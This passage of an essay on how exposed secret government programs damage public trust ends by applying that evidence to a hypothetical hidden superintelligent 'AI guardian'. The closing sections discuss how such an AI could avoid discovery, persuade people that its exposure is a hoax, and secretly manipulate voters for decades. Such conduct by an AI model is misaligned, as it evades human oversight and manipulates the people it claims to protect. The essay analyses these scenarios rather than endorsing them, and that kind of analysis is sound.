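For the individual vaccines, these falls are 12 to 20% of the average rate. Between districts at the 90th and 10th percentiles of Islamist support, the relative fall was 23 to 39%. The gap between districts had not been widening before the disclosure. This evidence is therefore stronger than the Tuskegee estimates, for which there was little earlier data to check.

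The vaccination cards don't record what parents believed, but at least some parents seem to have acted on the false theory and not only on the true story. The Taliban's rumor was mostly about girls, while a fear of spies would apply equally to girls and boys. For each standard deviation increase in Islamist support, polio vaccination fell by about three points more for girls than for boys.

The evidence is against another possible explanation, that vaccinators stopped visiting these districts. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann found that vaccination drives had not become less frequent there relative to other districts, and most of the children in the study were born before the Taliban began killing health workers in a campaign that started in July 2012. Parents in these districts also became less likely to consult a doctor or other formal health worker about a sick child.

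The economists also linked each standard deviation of Islamist support to about 0.8 more polio cases per district in a year, nearly doubling the average. This estimate is less reliable because it uses only four years of figures, including 2011, when the ruse was still secret for the first six months, and 2014, by which time attacks on vaccinators could have contributed.

The news alone probably didn't cause the fall. In districts with little support for Islamist parties, children's vaccination rates were similar before and after the disclosure. The fall was also larger where more people distrusted the mainstream media, even though those media had reported the ruse widely. In a supplement to their paper, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann explain this with a Bayesian model of their own. A parent who hears of the ruse multiplies her odds that vaccines are good by (1 − δ)/δ, where δ is how reliable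 she thinks such news is. If she also hears the Taliban condemn vaccines, she multiplies the odds again, by

(1 − *q*δ<sub>T</sub>) ÷ (1 − *q*(1 − δ<sub>T</sub>))

Here *q* is the chance she gives that the Taliban are honest, and δ<sub>T</sub> is how often she thinks honest Taliban would be right.

Suppose a parent is 70% sure that vaccines are good, and δ is 60%. The news lowers her confidence to 61%, so she still has her child vaccinated. If she sets both *q* and δ<sub>T</sub> at 80%, the Taliban's message lowers it further, to 40%, and she refuses. But if she thinks the Taliban would condemn vaccines whether or not they were good, *q* is zero and she stays at 61%. In this example, neither the exposure alone nor the propaganda alone would have changed her decision.

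The model assumes that safe vaccines and trustworthy health workers always go together, so a parent can't conclude that the vaccinator is a spy but the vaccine is fine. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann admit that distrust of vaccines is hard to separate from distrust of health workers. Real parents could have judged the two separately, and those who did would have reasoned better than the parents in the model.

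### Beliefs about the origin of AIDS

Some Black Americans have believed that the government created AIDS to kill Black people. The Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men to suffer from another sexually transmitted disease, was an obvious precedent. In the 1980s, Soviet intelligence officers also spread a story that the US military had made the virus.

Tuskegee is evidence of what officials were willing to do, but not of what they were able to do. Scientists have traced the main form of HIV to a chimpanzee virus that passed to people in the early twentieth century, long before anyone could have engineered it. This brings the 2% in the worked example close to zero, so even someone with a very low opinion of the government should reject the theory.

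The belief might still affect people's health. In a telephone survey of Black Americans that Laura Bogart and Sheryl Thorburn reported in 2005, men who believed more strongly in conspiracy theories about AIDS had more negative attitudes to condoms and used them less consistently. The survey can't show whether the belief came first, because a man who already dislikes condoms may welcome a reason to distrust the people who recommend them.

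Research on other health decisions doesn't show the same pattern. *Which Psychological Factors are Related to HIV Testing?* describes a study by Bohnert and Latkin of 1,430 Black Americans in an urban area where many people used drugs. People who believed the theories had about half the odds of never having been tested for HIV, compared with those who didn't. Someone who suspects the government of spreading a virus may be especially keen to get tested. *How populist-aligned views affect receipt of non-COVID-19-related public health interventions* reports that Clark and colleagues found no significant link between such beliefs and taking antiretroviral drugs among 113 HIV-positive adults in Houston, though a study that small could easily miss one. None of these surveys tested whether learning about Tuskegee had caused the beliefs.

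### UFOs and official cover stories

Officials themselves supplied some of the evidence for the false theory that UFOs were alien spaceships. In July 1947 an Army airfield in Roswell, New Mexico, announced that it had recovered a "flying disc", and the Army then said it was a weather balloon. In 1994 the Air Force concluded that the debris had probably come from a secret balloon project to detect Soviet nuclear tests. People were right to doubt the weather balloon story, though they had no good reason to believe in a spaceship. The historian Gerald Haines wrote in the CIA's journal in 1997 that flights by secret spy planes accounted for over half of the UFO reports of the late 1950s and the 1960s. UFO researchers dispute that figure. According to Haines, Air Force investigators knew about the planes but told the public that people had seen natural phenomena.

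Officers sometimes went beyond false explanations and made fake evidence. The Wall Street Journal's *The Pentagon Disinformation That Fueled America’s UFO Mythology* (2025) reports that in the 1980s an Air Force colonel gave the owner of a bar near Area 51 doctored photographs of flying saucers, which went up on the walls. The Air Force was developing stealth aircraft at the base and wanted anyone who glimpsed one to think of aliens. The colonel, by then retired, admitted this in 2023 to a Pentagon office investigating UFO claims.

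The same office found that for decades, certain new commanders of secret Air Force programs had received a picture of a flying saucer during their induction. Their superiors told them they were joining a project called Yankee Blue, which was copying the craft's technology, and must never mention it. Hundreds of people went through this, and many never learned it was fake. The motive is still unclear. It may have been a prank, a test of loyalty or something else. The defense secretary's office ordered an end to the practice in 2023.

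People who believed these officers may have been reasoning well. In the worked example, nobody had any evidence about the rumored program itself, but a retired commander's claim that he read about an alien craft in an official briefing is evidence of that kind. His listeners had no way of knowing that someone had fooled him too.

The Pentagon office published a report in 2024 that found no government cover-up of alien technology, but it left out the faked materials. According to the Journal, the Air Force had pressed for omissions to protect secret programs and careers. A Pentagon spokeswoman said the investigation of the fakes wasn't finished and promised a second report. The department had withheld one of the best explanations of why so many former officers believed in an alien program. When the Journal published the story, some readers commented online that the article must itself be disinformation.

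The Journal's reporting shows that officials spread false evidence, but it doesn't show how many people believed in UFOs because of it. Americans were reporting flying saucers decades before the colonel visited the bar.

### Olmsted's argument in *Real Enemies*

In the 1960s, the historian Richard Hofstadter attributed much American conspiracy thinking to a "paranoid style". Later scholars have put more of the blame on institutions. In a review of Kathryn Olmsted's 2009 book, Goldberg (2010) notes that these scholars think officials and journalists help teach citizens to fear conspiracies.

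Olmsted's *Real Enemies* covers the period from the First World War to the attacks of September 11, 2001. She treats the war as a turning point. As the federal bureaucracy grew, Americans became more afraid of the government itself. Jacksonian America (2012), a history blog, summarizes the cycle she describes. Officials feared a conspiracy against the government, so they conspired against citizens and covered it up. Citizens then developed their own theories about what the officials were hiding, and official attacks on those theories seemed to prove that there was something to hide.

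COINTELPRO fits the first part of this cycle well. The FBI feared that Communists were using Martin Luther King, and it secretly tried to ruin him. When people learned of this, they had reason to ask whether the bureau had also been involved in his murder.

The murder of President John F. Kennedy allows a rough test of Olmsted's argument. In 1975 the Church Committee revealed that the CIA had plotted with the Mafia to kill Fidel Castro, and it later criticized the agency for not telling the Warren Commission, the official inquiry into Kennedy's death. Gallup found that the share of Americans who thought more than one person was involved in the murder rose from 52% in November 1963 to 81% in late 1976. The rise fits Olmsted's argument, but the revelations weren't the only possible cause. In March 1975 a national television program showed a bystander's film of the shooting, which many viewers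 thought showed a second gunman. About half of Americans had also suspected a conspiracy long before the plots against Castro became public.

### Do believers need a true precedent?

The early suspicion about Kennedy raises the objection that some people may be prone to conspiracy theories and cite real scandals afterward to justify what they would have believed anyway. *Belief in conspiracy theories*, a review of the research, reports that the best single predictor of believing one conspiracy theory is believing another. This applies even to theories that contradict each other, such as that Princess Diana was murdered and that she faked her own death, though no real scandal could be good evidence for both.

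Wagner-Egger, de Oliveira Fernandes and colleagues (2023), in *Do Real and Invented Scandals Fuel Beliefs in Conspiracy Theories?*, tested the objection more directly. Lubag (2024) reports in *New study reveals no impact of scandals on beliefs in conspiracy theories* that they divided 483 first-year university students into four groups. Some read about real scandals, such as Snowden's disclosures and the tobacco industry's denial that smoking causes cancer, and others about invented ones. Half answered questions about conspiracy theories before reading and half after. Reading first made no difference to their answers, whether the scandals were real or invented. Students who believed more conspiracy theories were also somewhat worse at recognizing real scandals, which counts against believers' claims that knowledge of history led them to such theories.

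But the experiment tested reminders rather than new revelations. A student who had known about Snowden for years had had time to revise her opinion of governments, so a reminder shouldn't change it. The Pakistani parents had learned something new about the kind of health worker who came to their own doors.

Other experiments suggest that beliefs do spread from one case to another. Trella and colleagues found that people who read statements affirming conspiracy theories, even theories set in fictional societies, became more suspicious in general. They also found that people who read generally suspicious statements became more willing to believe particular theories. These are the two steps in the worked example. In *Connecting the dots*, a text supporting conspiracy theories slightly raised belief in other existing theories, but not in one the researchers had made up.

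A false precedent can also make conspiracy theories more believable. *A gateway conspiracy?* reports that people who believed conspiracy theories about COVID-19 became more inclined toward such theories in general over the next six months. The effect apparently depends on whether people think the earlier conspiracy happened. The objection is therefore right that a true precedent isn't necessary, though a true one has the advantage that officials can't refute it.

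Signs of secrecy can also affect people who aren't especially prone to conspiracy theories. For *Classified or Coverup?* (2016), Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues recruited 2,524 Americans online and told them about TWA Flight 800, which exploded near New York in 1996. Investigators blamed a fuel tank, but some people believe the Navy shot the plane down by accident and the government covered it up. One group read official documents supporting the fuel tank explanation. Another read the same words with black boxes added over blank space, so that the government seemed to have censored something. A third group read recipes.

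On a scale from 1 to 6, belief in the conspiracy averaged 2.60 among people who read recipes, 2.32 among those who read the documents without black boxes, and 2.52 among those who read them with black boxes. The boxes canceled most of the benefit of publishing the evidence, and the last group did not differ significantly from the recipe group. The effect was small, but people in a second experiment also believed the conspiracy more after seeing the boxes. In both experiments, the effect did not depend on how inclined people were to believe in conspiracies.

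A suspicious disposition may explain who believes conspiracy theories better than it explains when belief grows. Many parents in Pakistan were already suspicious before July 2011, when news broke that the CIA had used a vaccination drive as cover in its search for Osama bin Laden. The rumor that vaccines cause infertility was also years old by then. Yet in the districts where the Taliban had the most support, vaccination fell mainly among children whose parents had to decide after the news came out.

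## Whether inquiries, apologies and payments restore trust

In May 2014 the White House announced that the CIA would no longer use vaccination campaigns as cover for spying. The promise was meant to prevent another case like the one in Abbottabad, but it could restore trust only if Pakistani parents heard and believed it.

After a secret program is exposed, a government can compensate the victims, punish the people responsible, prevent a repetition, or regain the public's trust. *Trust repair* means only the last of these, the recovery of trust that the exposure had reduced. The others may help, but a government can pay every victim in full and still not be believed. Trust can also recover without any remedy, as American trust in government did after September 11, 2001.

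To measure whether a remedy restored trust, researchers would need to know how much people trusted the institution before the exposure, after it, and after the remedy. They would also need a similar group that got no remedy, to check whether trust would have risen anyway. None of the historical cases has all of this, so the clearest evidence comes from experiments.

### Recovery after a lie

Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, had 262 people, nearly all aged 19 to 22, play seven rounds of a game with what they thought was a real partner. In each round a player had $6 to keep or pass on. If the player passed it, the money tripled to $18 and the partner chose how much to return. The researchers had scripted the partner to return nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later one. Players saw the partner's decision in each round even if they had kept their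 money.

Before the first two rounds, half the players also got false notes saying that the partner would return $12. Before the third round, some players got a written promise of $9 every time, some got an apology, some got both and some got neither.

Among players who got neither, those who had been lied to were no less willing than the others to pass money in the third round. Once the partner began to behave well, the other players soon trusted the partner again, but the deceived players lagged behind by an estimated 15 percentage points in the fourth round and 36 in the sixth.

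Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust harmed by deception never fully recovers, which is a strong claim to base on a seven-round game. They estimated a permanent gap of 37 points by extending a curve beyond the end of the game, and the margin of error is almost as large as the gap. The lies also persuaded more players to pass money in the second round, so more of the deceived players lost money. Part of the lasting damage could have come from losing money rather than from being deceived, although players who trusted their partner early on also tended to recover their trust faster.

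The promise raised the share of players passing money in the third round by 58 percentage points if the partner had not lied to them, but by only about 7 points if the partner had lied. It made no significant difference in the long run, because several rounds of good behavior had the same effect. The apology had no significant effect at any stage, but it was a weak one that did not mention or explain the lies or offer to make up the loss.

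Good behavior repaired trust best in this game, but players could observe it at no risk. People who distrust an intelligence agency can't see for themselves over several years whether it obeys the law, because most of its work is secret. They have to rely on a court, a committee or an inspector to tell them, so they must trust that body first.

### Confession, denial and discovery

Whether an apology helps depends on what it admits. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, asked people to imagine they were hiring managers and watch a videotaped interview with a candidate accused of filing an incorrect tax return in her last job. People trusted her more if she apologized than if she denied the accusation when it was one of incompetence, but less when it was one of dishonesty. Anyone can learn tax law after making a mistake, but a person who admits to cheating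 confirms that she is willing to cheat.

Intelligence agencies routinely refuse to confirm or deny accusations. *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) found this to be a poor response to accusations about either competence or integrity, because it neither disputes the guilt nor shows any intention to improve.

These results seem to favor denial for governments accused of deceiving their citizens. But Kim and colleagues also found that if evidence of guilt came out later, people who had apologized were trusted more than people who had denied the charge. Exposed programs tend to leave such evidence in files. The Soviet government denied the Katyn murders for almost fifty years, and when it confessed, it had to answer for the denials as well as the killings. Fuoli and colleagues, however, found that denial worked better than apology for a company even when the evidence against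 it was strong.

A guilty institution could also confess before anyone accuses it. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, tested confession with a minor secret, using artificial intelligence (AI) for work. They ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, according to the business technology magazine Verdict. People who admitted using AI were trusted less, even if they said they had used it only for proofreading. They were trusted even less if someone else revealed it, which Schilke told the University of Arizona was "the worst possible outcome as far as trust is concerned".

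Someone who cares only about being trusted therefore has to estimate the chance of getting caught. Suppose that admitting a secret costs an agency 10 points of trust and being found out costs it 15. If *p* is the chance of discovery, silence costs 15*p* points on average, so confessing is better only if

*p* > 10 ÷ 15 ≈ 67%

Officials who keep a deep secret have reason to think they are unlikely to be found out, which may be why so few confess. The actual losses of trust are unknown, and using AI to write a report is a far less serious offense than injecting patients with plutonium.

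### Settlements in the United States and Canada

The survivors of the Tuskegee study and the families of the dead got compensation fairly quickly. In December 1974 the government agreed to pay $10 million to settle a lawsuit brought by Fred Gray, a civil rights lawyer. Each surviving man with syphilis got $37,500, and the heirs of each man who had died got $15,000. The government also promised the survivors medical care for life, and later extended it to wives and children who had caught the disease. It did not prosecute any of the doctors.

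An apology took another 23 years. On May 16, 1997, when eight of the men were still alive, President Clinton told survivors at the White House that the government's conduct had been "deeply, profoundly, morally wrong". No one can say whether the apology restored any trust, because the main surveys of the study's effect on trust came after it.

Clinton apologized for the radiation experiments in October 1995. A year later the Department of Energy agreed to a $4.8 million settlement for twelve people whom doctors had injected with plutonium or uranium. Most of the money went to their families, because nearly all of the patients were dead. A separate 1990 law includes an apology from Congress and allows uranium miners and people exposed to fallout from bomb tests to claim payments. Congress let the law lapse in June 2024. When it revived the law in July 2025, it added people who had lived downwind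 of the first bomb test, held in New Mexico 80 years earlier. The Advisory Committee surveyed patients before the settlement, and nobody repeated the survey afterward.

The American and Canadian governments paid former patients of a Montreal psychiatrist without admitting responsibility. Ewen Cameron, who worked at the Allan Memorial Institute, received money from the CIA's MKUltra program and the Canadian government for experiments in the 1950s and 1960s. He tried to erase patients' habits of thought with repeated electric shocks and weeks of drugged sleep, then played them recorded messages thousands of times. Many had come to him with ordinary depression or anxiety. In 1988 the CIA paid a group of former patients $750,000 to end a lawsuit. In 1992 Canada offered 100,000 Canadian dollars to each patient Cameron had reduced to a childlike state, and 77 people qualified at first. The Canadian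 government rejected many others because it judged that their treatment had not harmed them enough.

Requiring victims to prove how badly they were hurt before paying them can give them a new grievance against the government. Some applicants whom Canada refused to pay went to court, and in 2025 a Quebec judge allowed former patients and their families to bring a class action against the Canadian government, McGill University and the hospital. The lawsuit shows that the payments did not settle the matter for everyone, but nobody seems to have surveyed the patients who were paid.

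### Infected blood in Britain

Researchers know more about the victims of Britain's infected blood scandal. From the 1970s to the early 1990s, the National Health Service (NHS) gave more than 30,000 people blood or blood products contaminated with HIV or hepatitis viruses. The infections were a failure rather than a secret program, but in May 2024 an inquiry led by Sir Brian Langstaff, a retired judge, found that doctors had tested some patients without telling them and that officials had hidden the truth for decades. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak apologized the same day, and the government created the Infected Blood Compensation Authority (IBCA) to pay the victims and their relatives.

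In surveys commissioned by IBCA, the share of victims and relatives who considered it trustworthy rose from 34% to 55% between June and December 2025. Part of the rise may be due to the second survey including more people who had already been paid, who tend to think better of IBCA. Only 21% trusted it to pay quickly and 24% to act independently of the government, according to IBCA's *Key findings*.

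The table shows the share of each group that considered an institution trustworthy in December 2025.

| Institution | Victims and relatives | General public |
|---|---|---|
| IBCA | 55% | 29% |
| NHS | 44% | 68% |
| Department of Health and Social Care | 25% | 45% |
| UK government | 18% | 25% |

Victims and relatives had much more trust in IBCA, the new body paying them, than in the institutions that had harmed them or hidden the harm. The public's trust in IBCA was low mostly because 62% had no opinion of it. Victims and relatives trusted the NHS and the health department far less than the public did, but the gap was only seven points for the government as a whole, which few people in either group trusted. The scandal therefore seems to have done the most damage to trust in the agencies involved. These surveys began after the inquiry had reported, so they can't show whether the inquiry,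 the apology or the payments raised trust in the NHS from an even lower level.

One respondent told IBCA, "I don't completely trust anything to do with the blood scandal anymore." In the survey of the public, several people doubted that IBCA would pay everyone because they had heard that victims of the Post Office scandal were still waiting. A slow remedy for one scandal can apparently reduce confidence in the remedy for another.

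By August 25, 2026, the Infected Blood Compensation Authority (IBCA) had paid 3,512 people a total of about £2.26 billion, according to its *Registration and compensation progress update* (2026). Of these, 3,275 were infected people already registered with an older support scheme. IBCA had also received 20,487 registrations from people intending to claim, though some may have registered twice. About three quarters of the registrations came from people such as partners, parents and children of those infected, and IBCA had paid only 95 people in that group. According to its September update (IBCA, 2026), IBCA was contacting people it had already paid because new rules from October 1 might entitle them to more.

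The inquiry also kept working after its main report, and in July 2025 it recommended that victims have a proper way to raise concerns about the compensation. IBCA was still designing one the following March (IBCA, 2026). The inquiry's continued work may have put useful pressure on the government, but it also meant that victims kept hearing about the government's shortcomings. An inquiry that does its job well could lower trust for a time by finding more problems.

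### Britain's undercover police

Britain's other long inquiry concerns a fully secret program, the Special Demonstration Squad, which London's Metropolitan Police ran from 1968 to 2008. Its officers lived for years under false names among political activists, mostly left-wing. Some took the identities of dead children. Many deceived women into sexual relationships, and one fathered a child and then disappeared. The squad also gathered information on people campaigning with the family of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager whom racists murdered in 1993.

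Activists began to expose the spying in 2010, when they unmasked Mark Kennedy, an officer in a similar national unit. In November 2015 the police apologized to seven of the women and admitted that the relationships had been abusive and violated their human rights. The women also received compensation.

The government had set up a public inquiry earlier that year. In an interim report in June 2023 covering the years up to 1982, its chairman, the retired judge Sir John Mitting, concluded that the results had not justified the methods. He also judged the squad's legitimacy, concluding that if the public had known about those methods, "the SDS would have been brought to a rapid end". The inquiry was still hearing evidence in late 2025, ten years after it began, and some of the people spied on had died without learning what was in their files.

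No published poll seems to have tracked the targets' trust in the police before and after the apology. General polls about the Metropolitan Police can't fill this gap. The force's reputation fell sharply in these years, but that could also reflect a much better-known case, the 2021 murder of Sarah Everard by a serving officer who had pretended to arrest her.

### Correction or legalization

Even if victims never forgive the agency, an inquiry might show everyone else that the system can correct itself. Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith made the best-known argument of this kind in *Power and Constraint* (2012). He had challenged the legal basis of part of the secret surveillance program while working in the Justice Department under George W. Bush. Goldsmith argued that courts, Congress, inspectors general, journalists and human rights lawyers had watched the presidency more closely after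 September 11, 2001, than in any earlier war, and had forced it to change its policies.

For example, in 2006 the Supreme Court struck down the military tribunals that Bush had created for terrorism suspects. Congress then authorized a revised version, and Barack Obama kept the tribunals with further changes. As a candidate, Obama had criticized many of Bush's policies, but he continued them in office. Goldsmith thought the fights over these policies had made them more legitimate, since two presidents, both parties in Congress and the courts had by then examined them. This fits Easton's idea that a scandal can leave support for the system intact.

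Critics can describe the same events as officials breaking the law, getting caught and having the law changed to suit them. Bush's warrantless wiretapping became public in 2005. In 2008 Congress passed Section 702, which made much of that surveillance legal, and gave the telephone companies that had cooperated immunity from lawsuits. Britain's Parliament put GCHQ's bulk powers into a published law after Snowden revealed them. In 2021, while Mitting's inquiry was still hearing evidence, Parliament passed a law that lets the police and other agencies authorize their undercover agents to commit crimes. That law was mainly a response to a court case about MI5, the domestic security service, but it was unlikely to reassure people who had been spied on.

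Goldsmith's case is also weakened by the fact that when his book appeared, the NSA was secretly collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk. Most of the watchers he praised did not know about it, and some of those who did were forbidden to speak. But once Snowden revealed the program, they acted much as Goldsmith would have predicted, and Congress ended it in 2015. Reforms sometimes ban what was exposed rather than legalizing it, as Ford's order against opening mail did.

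Even a law that legalizes an exposed surveillance program makes it more accountable, because citizens can read the law and their representatives can repeal it. Congress could let Section 702 lapse in 2026, whereas nobody could have voted to end Bush's program while it was secret. Greater accountability doesn't necessarily make people trust the agencies, however.

The polls give little evidence that self-correction restores general trust. Trust in government did not recover after Nixon left office, though many people praised his fall as proof that the system worked. Trust might have fallen further without the investigations, so this isn't a fair test of Goldsmith's whole argument. Pew came closest to a direct test of a reform when it found that approval of NSA surveillance did not change after Obama's speech on new limits for the agency, though many people had not heard about the speech.

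## What the cases predict about a hidden AI guardian

A government that loses people's trust can hold an inquiry or call an election. A hidden AI guardian, a superintelligent AI that secretly looks after humanity, would stand outside all such procedures. The argument that discovery would ruin its authority has six premises:

1. People may discover the guardian.
2. Discovering it would damage their trust.
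3. The guardian's good intentions would not prevent the damage.
4. The damage would spread and last.
5. Nobody could reliably repair it.
6. What holds for states also holds for the guardian.

An argument with six premises can fail even if each one is plausible. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all six were true would be only 26%.

### How often insiders leak

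People who dismiss conspiracy theories often say that somebody would have talked by now. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, turned this remark into a formula. Suppose each insider has a chance *p* of giving the secret away in any one year. One insider stays silent with a chance of 1 − *p*, and *N* insiders all stay silent with a chance of (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. The chance that at least one of them talks is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. Grimes treats this as the average number of leaks per year. He also assumes that leaks come at random, so a secret that has lasted twenty years is as likely to come out next year as a new one. In a later article, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, he calls this process "memoryless". The chance of a leak within *t* years is then

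L = 1 − exp(−*t*(1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>))

Grimes's lowest estimate of *p* is about 4 in a million. With 30,000 insiders, that gives about 0.113 expected leaks a year, or 0.68 over six years, so L = 1 − exp(−0.68) ≈ 49%. With 1,000 insiders, it gives about 0.004 a year, or 0.1 over 25 years, so L is about 10%.

The 49% is one of Grimes's assumptions rather than a prediction. He estimated *p* from three exposed programs, and the lowest value came from PRISM, the NSA program that Edward Snowden revealed. Grimes counted all 30,000 NSA employees as insiders, set the program's duration at six years, and assumed that its chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time Snowden acted. Putting the same numbers back into the formula therefore gives about the same answer. The 10% is a prediction, but it depends heavily on *p*. Grimes's estimate of *p* from a scandal over unsound forensic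 tests at the FBI was 60 times higher, and with that value, 1,000 insiders would be over 99% likely to leak within 25 years.

Grimes's method has two possible errors that would bias the result in opposite directions, and nobody can say which is larger. The first is counting whole agencies, which makes people look too discreet. Robbins (2017) points out in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* that perhaps only hundreds or even tens of people knew about PRISM. If 300 did, *p* would be 100 times higher. Grimes overcounted on purpose, to be generous to the conspirators. The second error comes from studying only exposed secrets. Secrets that never came out would lower the average, so leaving them out makes people look too talkative. Hagen (2022) makes this a central objection in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, and Grimes admits that the bias is possible.

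Hagen also doubts that the three programs tell us much about other secrets. The Tuskegee doctors, for example, published their results in medical journals. The philosopher M Dentith had objected earlier that none of the people who exposed the three programs was a conspirator. Snowden, for instance, revealed a program that other people ran. Hagen thinks Grimes could fairly reply that they all worked for the institutions involved. However, the burglars who exposed COINTELPRO did not work for the FBI.

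The mathematics has smaller problems. Grimes (2016) acknowledged in *Correction* that the original article mishandled cases where the number of insiders changes over time, though this doesn't affect the calculations above. The formula also treats a probability, which can't exceed one, as a yearly rate, so even with a billion insiders it gives only a 63% chance of a leak in the first year.

For a guardian with no human insiders, *N* is zero and the formula gives L = 0 however long the secret lasts. Grimes considered only leaks from inside, so this result doesn't rule out discovery by other means. Ross (2022), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, reaches a similar limit by a different argument, concluding that the tendency of insiders to talk can't rule out small conspiracies that never need new members. Dentith (2022), in *Suspicious conspiracy theories*, discusses Charles Pigden's idea of "defectibility",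 which is high when an insider has little to lose and much to gain by betraying a secret. A lone guardian has no colleagues who could be bribed or feel guilty. If it consisted of many cooperating AI systems, it would have insiders of a sort, but nobody knows what *p* would be for them.

The people who built the guardian might also know about it. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an essay about AI that matches the best humans at every mental task, predicts that companies will hide such a system for some months, with only a few dozen people responsible for checking whether it is trustworthy. If 50 people knew about a guardian, Grimes's lowest value of *p* gives a 0.2% chance of a leak in ten years, and his highest gives about 11%. If his model is roughly right, a small group could probably keep the secret for a decade.

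### Discovery without a leak

Someone could notice the guardian's effects. In Asimov's story, Susan Calvin works out what the Machines are doing from the misfortunes of their opponents. But an absence of disasters has more than one possible explanation. Suppose experts believe that each year brings a 10% chance of a catastrophic laboratory accident, and none happens for 50 years. If their estimate were right, the chance of this would be about 0.5%, but most would conclude that they had overestimated the danger, not that a hidden AI had been preventing accidents. A guardian that intervened often, by changing what millions of people read, would leave much more evidence.

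The guardian could also reveal itself voluntarily, as Truman revealed the secret bomb program when he announced the atomic bomb. But it would have little reason to do so if it expected to stay hidden, and a superintelligent AI might well expect that.

The essay on secret AI points out that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. A rival government's AI might similarly detect a hidden guardian that no citizen had noticed. The rival could publish what it knew, or keep quiet and use the knowledge. It could also forge evidence of a guardian that didn't exist, so its announcement alone would not prove that there was one.

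Whoever found the guardian would still have to convince other people. Hagen gives the example of Lloyd Jowers, who said he had played a small part in the murder of Martin Luther King and implicated government agencies. A civil jury accepted this, but the government rejected it and the press paid little attention. Hagen uses the confession only as evidence that confessions often fail to persuade, not as proof of a plot. A person who announced that a hidden AI ran the world would sound less credible than Jowers did. Someone could therefore discover the guardian without exposing it, and nobody can usefully estimate the chance of discovery or exposure.

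### Trust, good intentions and repair

The state cases support the claim that discovery damages trust, though with exceptions. Many Americans stopped admiring the FBI, yet about half still viewed the NSA favorably after Snowden's leaks. The mildest reactions were mostly to secret programs aimed at foreigners. A guardian that steered humanity would keep its secret from everyone it affected, so a mild reaction is less likely.

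But a fully hidden guardian would have no reputation to lose. People can't trust something they have never heard of, or believe in its right to rule, so the guardian would have power without legitimacy. Discovery would give people their first chance to accept or reject it. The argument is wrong to say that the guardian would lose its authority, at least if authority means legitimacy. It would more likely fail to gain any. People could, however, lose trust in the governments, elections and news that they had thought humans controlled. A guardian with a known public job, like Asimov's Machines, would also risk its own reputation.

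Good intentions would probably reduce the damage to trust without preventing it, as in the experiments on benevolent lies. A guardian that had just admitted to hiding for decades would need people to believe its explanation for hiding.

The claim that the damage would spread and last has less support. The cases show that this can happen, but not that it usually does. Distrust seems to have spread widely during Watergate and after the CIA's vaccination ruse, but general trust briefly recovered after September 11, 2001, and hardly changed after Snowden's disclosures.

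Hardly anyone has measured whether official remedies restore trust. In one experiment, the remedy that worked best was good behavior that people could see for themselves. A guardian could behave well in public for years, but people less intelligent than it would struggle to tell whether they were seeing everything it did.

### How a guardian differs from a state

**Researchers can study only the secrets that came out.** These may be unusually bad ones, since an appalled insider has more reason to talk. If so, the known cases overstate how angry people would be about an average secret. They also probably understate how long a superintelligent AI could hide. Both errors make the argument look stronger than it is. On the other hand, if a guardian is very good at hiding, people may learn about it only in the middle of a disaster or from a rival that wants to destroy it.

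**A guardian's benefits might be real but impossible to check.** An independent board could check officials' claims about the NSA's telephone program against the agency's records. But if a guardian said it had prevented a nuclear war, the main evidence would be the absence of a war and some records that it could have forged. Experiments have found that people tend to forgive secret operations that succeed, but the researchers told participants as a fact that the operation had worked. A guardian could not count on the same forgiveness, which makes the predicted damage worse. The problem would be smaller for benefits that outsiders could test, such as a cure that any laboratory could make from the guardian's instructions.

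**Nobody could subpoena the guardian or vote it out.** Citizens can reject officials and still support the system, but a single guardian would be both the official and the system, so people who rejected its conduct would have nothing left to support. This makes a loss of legitimacy more likely, but the loss may matter less. Rulers are threatened by a legitimacy crisis because they need soldiers, taxpayers and clerks to cooperate. A guardian that controlled machines directly would not need them, and could keep its power indefinitely even if everyone stopped accepting its right to use it. A guardian that worked mainly by persuading people would be more vulnerable, because people who knew about it could ignore its advice if they could recognize which advice came from it.

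**A hidden guardian could shape the reaction to its own exposure.** Governments also try to do this, as when the Ford administration used the murder of a CIA officer to turn people against the investigators. An AI could influence each person separately. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports studies in which the participants knew they were talking to an AI and had read a warning that some of what they saw might be inaccurate. A superintelligent guardian would presumably be more persuasive and might not identify itself. It could make the discovery look like a hoax or make people grateful to it.

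This would reduce the visible damage but make public opinion worthless as evidence. If 80% of people told pollsters that they forgave the guardian, nobody could know whether they had made up their own minds. People who realized this might distrust the guardian even more.

**Any event since the guardian was built would become suspect.** *Topic Modeling Reveals Distinct Interests within an Online Conspiracy Forum* quotes psychologists who think that learning of one successful secret plot suggests "that many such plots are possible". People can test suspicions about human conspirators, such as the theory that the government created AIDS, by asking what the conspirators were able to do. But a superintelligent AI might have been able to arrange almost anything that happened after it was built. Someone who lost a job or an election could reasonably wonder whether the guardian was responsible, and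 historians might be unable to answer.

*PeerPen* (2026) describes a modest version of this problem in its study of a tool that uses AI to help people write supportive comments in online mental health communities. Participants worried that people who knew such tools existed would doubt every comment, including those written without help. *PeerPen* calls this "authorship spillover" and argues that making the comments better would not solve it. The participants were predicting how a community would react, and nobody has yet measured whether they were right. If they were, this effect would make the damage from discovering a guardian spread further than in most of the state cases.

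### Two guardians

Two hypothetical guardians each save ten million lives. One notices that a terrorist group is making a deadly virus and secretly alters the group's equipment so that the virus can't spread. The other concludes that certain politicians would start a war, so for thirty years it secretly changes what undecided voters read to make those politicians narrowly lose. Investigators later discover both guardians and authenticate their records.

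Both guardians meant well and acted without asking anyone, but the state cases suggest that people would be much angrier with the one that steered elections, because it manipulated the people it was protecting. The pandemic guardian acted against attackers and only kept the people it protected uninformed, as the codebreakers of Bletchley Park did.

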